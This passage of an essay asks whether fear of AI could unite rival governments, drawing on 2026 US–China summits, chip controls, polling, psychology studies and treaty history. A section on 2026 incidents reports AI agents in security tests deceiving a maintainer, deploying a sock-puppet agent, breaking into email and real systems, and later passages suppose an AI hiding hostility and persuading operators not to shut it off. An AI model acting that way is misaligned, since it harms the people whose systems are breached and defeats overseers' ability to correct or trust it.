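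Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about security risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". His statement does not commit either country. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

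The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Taken literally, this goes well beyond what Biden and Xi agreed, because it would cover drones, missile defence and the choice of targets as well as nuclear weapons. But Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), found it in no written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how it would work. Trump and Xi were evidently able to put an agreement in writing when they wanted to, since they signed their declaration with Putin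 on the day of the talks.

| Meeting in 2026 | Written down | Only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing signed on AI | The leaders discussed guardrails |
| Washington, September | Both governments: a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails |
| Shenzhen, November | China only: Xi's call to keep AI under human control | Trump: some "joint guardrails" are needed. Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI |

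### Chips and copied models

Each of these steps came within weeks of a hostile one. Before the May summit, Kratsios wrote a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, three American security agencies used the same phrase about six named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

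The agencies were objecting to distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and its American rival Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice in talks that July. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

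The most capable AI models need thousands of specialised chips, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia, and the United States restricts exports of these chips to China. Chinese companies had got around this by renting the chips in data centres abroad. A new American rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the meeting left unresolved.

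Unnamed sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026) that if Moonshot lost this access entirely, the gap between its major releases would double to a year or more. If they are right, the rule would slow an AI developer more than anything the two governments have agreed on for safety, though it is intended to slow only the rival's developers.

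Sears's distinction fits these months well. The same officials described AI both as a danger to everyone and as a contest with China, and the binding rules came from the second description. Bessent says the two are compatible, and in principle he is right, since the superpowers signed treaties in the 1970s while they were building missiles. But those treaties limited what both sides could build, and nothing that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 does so.

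### Calls to slow down

Calls for restraint have come mostly from people in the industry. In March 2023, thousands of researchers and executives signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the largest models for six months, but none did. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Hinton in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies spent the next three years competing to build more powerful systems.

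*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026, was different because its signatories worked for the companies building AI. More than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. They wanted governments to be able to slow development before they needed to, and to have some means of checking that other countries were slowing down too, but they did not ask for an immediate halt. The Baruch Plan failed over a larger version of this verification problem.

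Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that American law require frontier companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block dangerous training, and a company with a model much stronger than its last would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause.

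He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. One company that waits while others carry on changes very little, a problem that students also faced in Barrett and Dannenberg's games. That is a reason for a law, and eventually a treaty, since an American law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing.

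David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was trying to write rules that would protect it from competition, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some basis. Large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones, and a government that trusts Anthropic about the danger will probably also trust it about the remedy. But the plan is aimed at the few companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, and the waiting period would set the leader back most. Even a selfish motive would not prove the plan wrong, as DuPont's support for ozone controls showed.

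Even the people most alarmed about AI appeal to rivalry when they want a government to listen. Constantin reports that Christiano asked companies to stop improving their training methods "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He argued partly that an adversary could steal the methods and race ahead if American companies later slowed down for safety. Amodei has long supported strict chip controls, and in January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Both men may well believe that their country's lead gives it room to be careful, but Chinese officials who hear the argument will mainly notice that they are the adversary in it.

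### The break-ins of 2026

Supporters of stronger controls on AI often say that governments will act together after a near miss. Several near misses occurred in 2026. They involved AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

Field describes a case from Christiano's lecture. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, was testing an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude. To complete its challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done, set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user who supported the change, and broke into the maintainer's email.

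Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four more cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. By mid-October OpenAI had published nineteen cases of its agents misbehaving.

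The most politically serious incident was in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was preparing tougher rules for AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

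A program run by a US company broke into Australia's health system, a clear case for a joint response. The two countries are close allies, and both belong to a network of government AI testing institutes that began work in 2024. Yet the Australian government responded with plans for national rules.

The American government also acted on its own. An executive order in June created a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government access to their strongest models up to thirty days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July. So the American government can take a model off the market within days, but no other government had a say in the decision.

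The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September is the best evidence on the other side. It came at the end of a summer of break-ins, and warning a rival about accidents makes little sense unless both governments expect them. However, the Chinese list of outcomes does not mention any of the break-ins, and Bessent presents the channel as a way to avoid misunderstandings as much as to contain a runaway system. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could cross borders. Five months after the Medicare breach, no government had proposed an equivalent duty for AI incidents, under which Canberra would have been told sooner.

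These cases are only a mild test of whether shared danger pulls governments together. Nobody is known to have died, the companies mostly reported the cases themselves, and there is nothing to show on television when a web portal is breached. A disaster with thousands of victims might have a different effect. But if shared danger does unite governments, a smaller scare should at least produce smaller joint measures, and so far almost all the measures have been national.

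Of the four steps, governments reached a shared recognition of the danger at Bletchley, though Washington has since partly withdrawn from it. Their joint action consists of a dialogue and an incident channel, which required neither power to give anything up. They have not begun the other two steps, shared authority and shared loyalty.

### What the public thinks

Many people are uneasy about AI, but how many varies widely by country. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent felt both equally. Half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

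Pew did not include China, where people seem much more optimistic about AI. Ipsos found in 2024 that 83 per cent of its Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and some respondents may have been cautious about criticising a national priority. These factors are unlikely to explain the whole 44-point gap, so the publics of the two countries that would have to agree do not fear AI equally.

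These questions are about AI in general, so someone who is concerned may be thinking of losing a job rather than of extinction. Pollsters ask about catastrophe mostly in English-speaking countries. In June 2025 YouGov found that 43 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race, up from 37 per cent three months earlier. In a 2024 University of Queensland survey, about eight in ten Australians agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, wording close to that of the statement company heads signed in 2023. People can easily agree with that without being worried, so the American figure is probably the better guide to how many are.

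Majorities in many countries want international rules. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and about three quarters expected international laws to play a part. In a 2024 University of Maryland survey, a similar share of Americans wanted their government to help set up an international agency that could inspect large AI projects. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, reported in October 2025 that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should build it until it was proven safe, or ever.

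A Pew survey on whom people trust to regulate AI effectively suggests that many would hesitate to accept rules made by foreigners. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own government and 53 per cent the European Union, but only 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent China. An international authority would need the consent of the United States and China, the two powers the public trusts least to regulate AI.

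Many Americans also have conflicting wishes about AI. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing the technology more slowly, and 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Polls in 1946 found much the same conflict over the atomic bomb.

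## Whether AI could become the common enemy that nuclear weapons were not

Niebuhr and Fagley accepted that fear can unite people, but only against somebody in particular. An atomic bomb does nothing until a government decides to drop it, so Americans in 1946 feared the Russians more than the bomb. An AI system that worked against its makers would be a different kind of danger, because people could name it, list what it had done and argue about its goals. It would also belong to no nation, even if a company in one nation had built it. Reagan's example of such an enemy was an imaginary one, invaders from space.

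The COVID-19 virus had no aims, so people who wanted someone to blame chose a foreign government. An AI system that deceives the people trying to stop it, as an agent did on a small scale in a British test in 2026, looks much more like an opponent.

A hostile AI would also avoid the drawback that made Sherif give up on common enemies, because an alliance of every nation would have no human group outside it to fight. These differences make AI a better candidate for a common enemy than nuclear weapons, provided that governments recognise the threat in time and blame the AI rather than the country that built it.

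### Hinton on what rivals have in common

Geoffrey Hinton has repeatedly argued that rival states will cooperate against an AI takeover, though not against most other dangers from AI. At a Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences seminar in late 2024, he said the big arms-selling countries would not collaborate on autonomous weapons because they were all busy making them. He predicted the opposite for a takeover, saying "We'll get collaboration on that" because no country wants it to happen. Alicia Shapiro's AiNews article *Geoffrey Hinton* reports that he compared such cooperation with Soviet and American efforts to prevent nuclear war. He added that China's leaders would want people to stay in control because they want to keep their own power.

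Geoffrey Hinton made the same argument in Shanghai in July 2025. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, gives cyberattacks as his example of a use of AI on which countries were unlikely to cooperate. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) quotes him as saying, "People cooperate when interests are aligned." He expected any country that found a good way to prevent an AI takeover to share it gladly, and suggested that each country do its own research on making AI benevolent and publish the results. According to TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, he also proposed an international coalition of AI safety institutes.

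This plan depends on whether the techniques for making an AI benevolent can be separated from those for making it smarter. Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) quotes Hinton as saying that the two "may be moderately independent". If so, a country can share the first and keep the second to itself. It loses nothing when its rival uses the shared techniques, and it becomes safer, because a rival's AI that escaped would threaten everyone.

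Nuclear history offers some support for the idea that rivals can share safety methods. In December 1962 an American defence official publicly described the locks that stop unauthorised people from firing a warhead, partly in the hope that Moscow would fit them too. But after 2001 Washington reportedly declined to give Pakistan the same kind of lock, partly because it might have revealed too much about American warheads. Countries can easily share safety methods only when doing so reveals no secrets about their power, and Hinton claimed only "moderate" independence between the two.

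Even if he is right, his argument is about interests, not loyalty. Oppenheimer had said much the same about enemies and the bomb. Two governments that exchange safety research are acting jointly, but they give up little, and neither has agreed to obey anyone.

### Experiments with robot workers

Some psychologists have found evidence that thinking about machines makes people feel closer to one another. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies with more than 3,000 people. The researchers expected robots to make the differences between humans look small, and they measured attitudes to immigrants and to people of another race, religion or sexual orientation.

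| Study | People | How robots came in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | People rated how anxious robots and various groups made them | Those more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced |
| 2 | 323 | Some read that robots were taking jobs, others that robots were a fad | Slightly less prejudice in the first group on two of three measures |
| 3 | 599 | Some also rated a humanoid robot as a doctor, politician or child's spouse | They rated other groups about 8 points higher out of 100 |
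| 4 | 729 | Some shared out bonuses in an imaginary community that included robots | The gap between white and Black workers fell from $4.67 to $1.29 |
| 5 | 583 | Some wrote about the growing robot workforce | They identified with about one more group, but overall prejudice did not change |
| 6 | 607 | Some read that robots might soon take jobs, marry people and run for office | They rated other groups about 5 points higher out of 100 |

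The average effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had thought about robots would be less prejudiced than one who had not about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the fifth and sixth studies, people who thought about robots also felt closer to humanity as a whole, and people who felt closer tended to be less prejudiced. In a newspaper article, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, Jackson, Gray and Castelo (2020) compared the effect to the film *Independence Day*, in which nations unite against an alien attack.

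The comparison goes further than the experiments can support. In the fourth study, the robots lived beside humans as rough equals, not as invaders. Jackson and his co-authors note that the effect appeared even when nothing in the task was threatening. In the third study, an immigrant may have seemed a better son-in-law simply by comparison with a humanoid robot. In the sixth, participants had to consider how they would feel about other humans, which practically gave away the result the researchers wanted. None of the studies measured attitudes towards foreigners abroad, or towards sharing authority with them.

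Other evidence suggests the opposite. The same paper reports that, among 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years also became more openly prejudiced, partly because of rising unemployment. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) combined twelve studies of 31,581 people. In American and European surveys going back to 1986, people who worried more about automation thought worse of immigrants. In an experiment about layoffs, automation made participants more likely to discriminate against immigrant workers.

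*Misattributed blame* (2021) suggests that many American workers threatened by automation blame foreigners for its effects. Using a 2016 national survey, it found that workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and to want less immigration. Correcting the mistake may not help. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which people saw evidence that automation threatened jobs far more than immigration or trade did, but they didn't change their views on immigration or trade.

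The closest thing to a replication by another team is *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2024). In one of its eight studies, 400 people read news articles adapted from the second American study, then rated how much they cared about one particular person's needs. When that person was an outsider, those who had read that robots would replace human labour averaged 3.76 out of 7, against 4.26 for those who had read that robots were a fad. When the person was someone they felt close to, the article made no difference. In another study, 161 people at a university wrote to poor children in remote areas. Letters from those who had first described how robots threatened them were about 40 per cent shorter on average, although letter lengths varied widely.

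Xu and colleagues also analysed a 2012 survey of 26,751 Europeans. People who saw robots as more of a threat were somewhat less supportive of humanitarian aid outside the European Union. The researchers argue that the American experiments made people notice robots, while their own made people feel threatened. They found that the threat made people anxious about the future of humanity, as Cousins would have wanted, but that this anxiety made them less helpful. They suggest that people do not think a robot has enough of a mind to confront, so they look for a human to blame.

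Machines bring people together by seeming different from them, and that difference is shrinking. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people who encountered AI with social and emotional skills saw other people as less human. The effect was weaker when the AI seemed only clever. According to PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, in one of the experiments, with 195 people, perceiving such skills in a robot made participants more willing to mistreat human employees.

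These effects are all small, and most were measured in a single session. Together they suggest that people feel closer to one another when they think of AI as another kind of being, and grow more hostile to outsiders when they think of it as a competitor for jobs. People are likely to see AI as a competitor long before they see it as an enemy. By the time a takeover looked likely, fear about jobs might already have made voters less willing to share anything with foreigners.

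### The danger has a builder

People who hope that danger will unite humanity often cite films. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Brian Wong, a philosopher in Hong Kong, mentions *The Wandering Earth* and *Project Hail Mary*, in which nations cooperate because something has gone wrong with the Sun. Nobody on Earth caused that danger, whereas American and Chinese companies are competing to build the most capable AI. A government that fears AI can therefore easily come to see the other country's AI as the threat.

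Politicians encourage this by talking as if the danger were losing the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and executives, especially in the United States but also in China, use the idea of an arms race to resist rules at home. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" and said that America would beat China through innovation, not by burdening developers with European-style regulation.

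The public may be less eager to race. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports a British survey in which 89 per cent agreed that companies should prove AI products safe before releasing them, even if this slowed things down. Only 38 per cent thought keeping up with other countries was important enough to justify lighter rules. But the two leaders in AI are the United States and China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation and that Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation.

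That survey also found that people who saw AI as riskier gave safety more weight relative to innovation. People who already favoured working with other countries, even if it meant giving up some sovereignty, were more supportive of international rules. This fits Coser's view that a threat mostly strengthens ties that already exist.

The best reply to the objection is that an AI that had escaped its owner would make it harder to blame a rival, because the owner would be its first victim. A government might well feel some sympathy for a competitor that had lost control of its own system, but it might also accuse the competitor of recklessness, as Washington accused Beijing over COVID-19. If the system were attacking only one country, people there would probably suspect that the rival had sent it.

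### Why agreeing about takeover may not stop a race

A country that falls behind in AI could lose military and economic power. Falling behind in nuclear weapons had the same effect, but giving up CFCs did not. A simple model shows how governments may race towards an AI takeover even if Hinton is right that none of them wants one.

Suppose two countries each choose between careful and fast AI development. If one goes fast while the other is careful, the fast one gains 10 in power and the careful one loses 10. If they choose the same speed, neither gains. Each fast programme, but no careful one, has some chance of producing an AI that escapes control, in which case each country would lose 100.

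If both governments put that chance at 5 per cent, a government that goes fast against a careful rival gains 10 − 5 = 5, but gains nothing if it is careful too. Against a fast rival, it loses 10 + 5 = 15 by being careful and only about 10 by going fast, because two fast programmes bring a 9.75 per cent chance of losing 100. So both go fast, and both are worse off than if they had been careful.

At a 20 per cent chance, the result reverses. Going fast against a careful rival is now worth 10 − 20 = −10. Against a fast rival, being careful is worth −30 and going fast is worth −36. Each country is careful whatever the other does, without needing a treaty or trust. The result reverses at a chance of about 11 per cent.

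As Hinton says, countries share an interest in preventing an AI takeover, whether or not their leaders think one is likely. But the people advising those leaders disagree about how likely a takeover is far more than physicists disagreed about what an atomic bomb would do.

The model's numbers are invented, and a careful programme would not be perfectly safe. But the model shows that governments need an agreement to avoid a modest danger and may not need one if their leaders believe the danger is very large. It also identifies an advantage AI has over the bomb as a common enemy. Governments could control their bombs, so having more of them always looked useful. An AI that its owner cannot control gives the owner no power, so a government that really believed it could not control an AI would have little reason to want one.

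The same reply does not work for AI that obeys its owner. A system that designs weapons or breaks into foreign networks on command is valuable to its owner and dangerous to everyone else, much like a missile. Governments would have to agree about AI systems without being able to tell reliably in advance whether they will obey.

### A danger that people describe differently

Countries can unite against a common enemy only if they agree on what it is. *AI's greatest risk* (Inquirer, 2025), by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that governments now compete to define AI risk. The United States stresses existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes its companies essential partners in any solution. Europe stresses ethics and trustworthiness, where it has experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety a global public good that a few countries should not monopolise.

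Some of this was already out of date when it appeared, since the Trump administration had turned against such talk months earlier. But that rather supports the scholar's point, because the US government's account of the danger changed with the administration while the technology kept improving. The scholar concludes that a single framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and that governments should let different ones compete. This would be reasonable for discrimination or job losses, where each country mostly suffers the consequences of its own mistakes, but much less so for an AI takeover, where everyone would suffer the consequences of the worst framework.

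Opinion could also split within countries. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain and lose from AI, and argues that politicians could use these beliefs for partisan ends. Dolan (2026) writes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that the beliefs tend to follow existing political divisions. If one party becomes associated with warnings about AI, the other will have a reason to doubt them.

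Campaigners have tried to get round public scepticism by focusing on specific harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for this approach because policymakers respond to what voters consider important. It is probably a sensible way to get laws passed, but it does less to create a world community. Specific harms are the easiest to picture, but they usually have a company behind them and can be dealt with by a national court, without help from other countries.

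It is also unclear how capable an AI would have to be to take over. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for disaster. Wong suggests that officials and experts from both countries keep a joint list of warning signs, including models that seek power or act without human direction. Each government would then know which results its rival considers alarming, though the real threshold would remain unknown. A government could also stop at an agreed line without first accepting its rival's theory of the danger, which makes this one of the more practical proposals.

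### An enemy with friends

Hostile AI could have many human supporters, because people already work with AI, confide in it and make money from it, whereas an alien army would presumably have few. *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020) describes an experiment in which 81 people competed in teams of humans and robots. Participants generally preferred humans to robots, but they favoured robots on their own team over humans on the other team.

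People also tend to see AI as neutral in human conflicts. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports that a nationally representative sample of 1,054 Americans preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts. In a fact-checking task, 284 participants chose AI over partisans of the other side and even of their own, although they judged all of these sources equally competent. If both sides trusted the same system, it might help them settle disputes. But a system that sought power could exploit that trust, and Hinton thinks it would do so by persuading its operators not to turn it off.

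This evidence is weak, because favouring a teammate in a game is very different from helping a machine take over the world. Most people would probably abandon an AI that was openly killing people. Wars against human enemies have had collaborators too, and the allies of 1941 still won. It would be more dangerous if a government came to think that a powerful AI was on its side. Everyone else would then see the AI as that government's weapon and go back to fearing a rival.

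### An enemy that appears too late

If people would be as helpless against a superior AI as Hinton fears, a hostile AI would have good reason to seem friendly until nobody could stop it, so governments would get proof of the threat too late to act on it. An AI too weak to win would reveal its hostility more often, but one country could usually contain it alone, as happened with the incidents of 2026.

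AI could therefore become a common enemy only if a system were dangerous enough to frighten every government but weak enough for them to defeat together. Nobody can say how likely that is. There might be many such incidents before a fatal one if capability rises gradually and several companies have systems of similar strength, but there might be none if a system improves rapidly with little human involvement.

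Governments do not always need to suffer a disaster before they act. Americans gave up most CFC sprays years before anyone saw the ozone hole, and the superpowers signed the 1963 test ban treaty without having fought a nuclear war. But giving up spray cans was easy, and by 1963 the world had seen what a nuclear explosion could do.

### After the enemy is gone

Neither the alliance against Hitler nor Spain's sense of unity during the pandemic lasted long. A world that united to defeat a rogue AI might divide again just as quickly, with each government trying to salvage the AI's most useful parts.

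Nobody could defeat AI once and for all, as the Allies defeated Hitler. The knowledge of how to build it would survive, so governments would need to watch for the next dangerous system indefinitely. That would give common institutions a lasting purpose, as deterrence did for NATO. But the danger would also be permanent, and the Ukrainian surveys suggest that people get used to lasting dangers.

Western Europe offers a more hopeful example. In 1951, France, West Germany, Italy and the three Low Countries put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. France wanted to make another war with Germany impossible, and all six feared the Soviet Union. In 1954, after Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended, the French parliament rejected a plan for a joint European army. But the coal and steel authority survived, and the European Union that grew out of it outlived the Soviet Union.

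Even so, the six countries were neighbours, and American troops and money supported them. Still, the case suggests that a common enemy can have a lasting effect if governments create institutions while they are still frightened, and if people find the work of those institutions useful in peacetime. Niebuhr might have been more encouraged by this than by any declaration about humanity.

### Whether prevention needs a community

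Someone who mainly wants to avoid an AI catastrophe may not care whether anyone feels loyal to mankind. The ozone treaty worked without such loyalty. Rivals have also worked together against a common enemy. From late 2008, China and the United States both sent warships to fight pirates off Somalia, and in 2012 and 2013 their navies held joint exercises there. The pirates belonged to no rival, and stopping them gave neither navy an advantage over the other. Attacks fell sharply after 2011, while the two countries' rivalry in the Pacific kept growing.

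Wong similarly proposes that the United States and China work together to track and neutralise dangerous AI agents released by terrorists or other groups. Cooperation would be easier against these agents than against any other possible AI enemy, because neither government would have to restrain itself. But this cooperation would also do the least about the companies building the most powerful systems.

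Restraining those companies would take an agreement more like an arms treaty, and self-interest might support one under three conditions. Only a few countries would need to sign at first, each would have to be able to detect cheating before it led to disaster, and none could gain much by cheating. The first condition holds for now, since nearly all the leading developers are in two countries. The second is uncertain, because inspectors could monitor the chips and electricity that large training runs need, but copying a stronger model is cheaper and harder to detect. The third is largely unmet at present, because governments largely see advanced AI as a weapon that obeys them.

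Deudney's proposals for nuclear weapons suggest how an authority might work without a world government. As Jebari and Adler describe them, states would separate and slow down the means of destruction, and several independent authorities would have to agree before anyone could use them. For AI, this could mean that starting the largest training runs required approval from bodies in both countries. Each country could then refuse the other's training runs but not give it orders. A power to refuse requires less trust than a power to give orders, although it would still let a rival delay a project that a government considered vital.

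The main weakness of narrow agreements seems to be that they may not last. The American and Russian limits on long-range warheads lasted only until the two governments fell out. After a nuclear treaty lapses, both sides have some years to build more weapons and to negotiate again, but a lapse in AI controls might leave much less time if a takeover could not be undone. An agreement that depends on current interests must survive every change of government and every new advantage a country gains, for as long as anyone can build systems capable of a takeover. Loyalty to a world community would help most with this problem, because it would give countries a reason to stay in when leaving seemed to be in their interest.

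Trade benefits can also help keep countries in an agreement. Countries have stayed in the ozone treaty largely because they would lose by leaving, and members of an AI agreement could share chips, medical discoveries or access to the best models with one another and deny them to anyone who left. Such incentives are probably easier to create than loyalty. They would be least effective with a country that believed it was about to build an AI strong enough to make trade with the others unnecessary.

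### Signs that would be hard to fake

Governments can sign declarations, open hotlines and exchange testing methods without giving up anything important, so an observer who wanted to know whether fear of AI was producing more than joint action should look for decisions in which governments made sacrifices.

| What a government does | What it would show | What people might mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
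| Lets foreign inspectors into its leading laboratories and data centres, despite the risk to its secrets | Shared authority, if it cannot turn them away | Inspecting its own companies and publishing the results |
| Withdraws a model it wants because a joint body has ruled against it | Shared authority | Withdrawing a model after its own officials object |
| Accepts a limit that costs it a lead, with its rival under the same limit | Joint action at real cost | A limit above anything either side plans to build |
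| Helps a rival contain an escaped system and does not exploit the accident | Joint action, and perhaps some loyalty | Warning a rival through an incident channel |
| Goes on obeying the joint body after years without an accident, even when leaving would pay | Shared loyalty | Staying in because leaving would cost more trade |

Over the next few years, the best sign of whether AI is becoming a common enemy will be whether rival governments accept inspection, the issue on which the Baruch Plan failed. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors in 1987, when cheating would have gained it little. If the United States or China admitted inspectors while believing that AI might decide who led the world, it would be taking a much greater risk than Gorbachev did.

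The first reaction to a serious accident would be nearly as informative. If an American system escaped and damaged hospitals in several countries, Chinese officials could describe it as a common enemy or as proof that Americans were reckless. Both descriptions would be plausible, and American officials would have the same choice if the system were Chinese.
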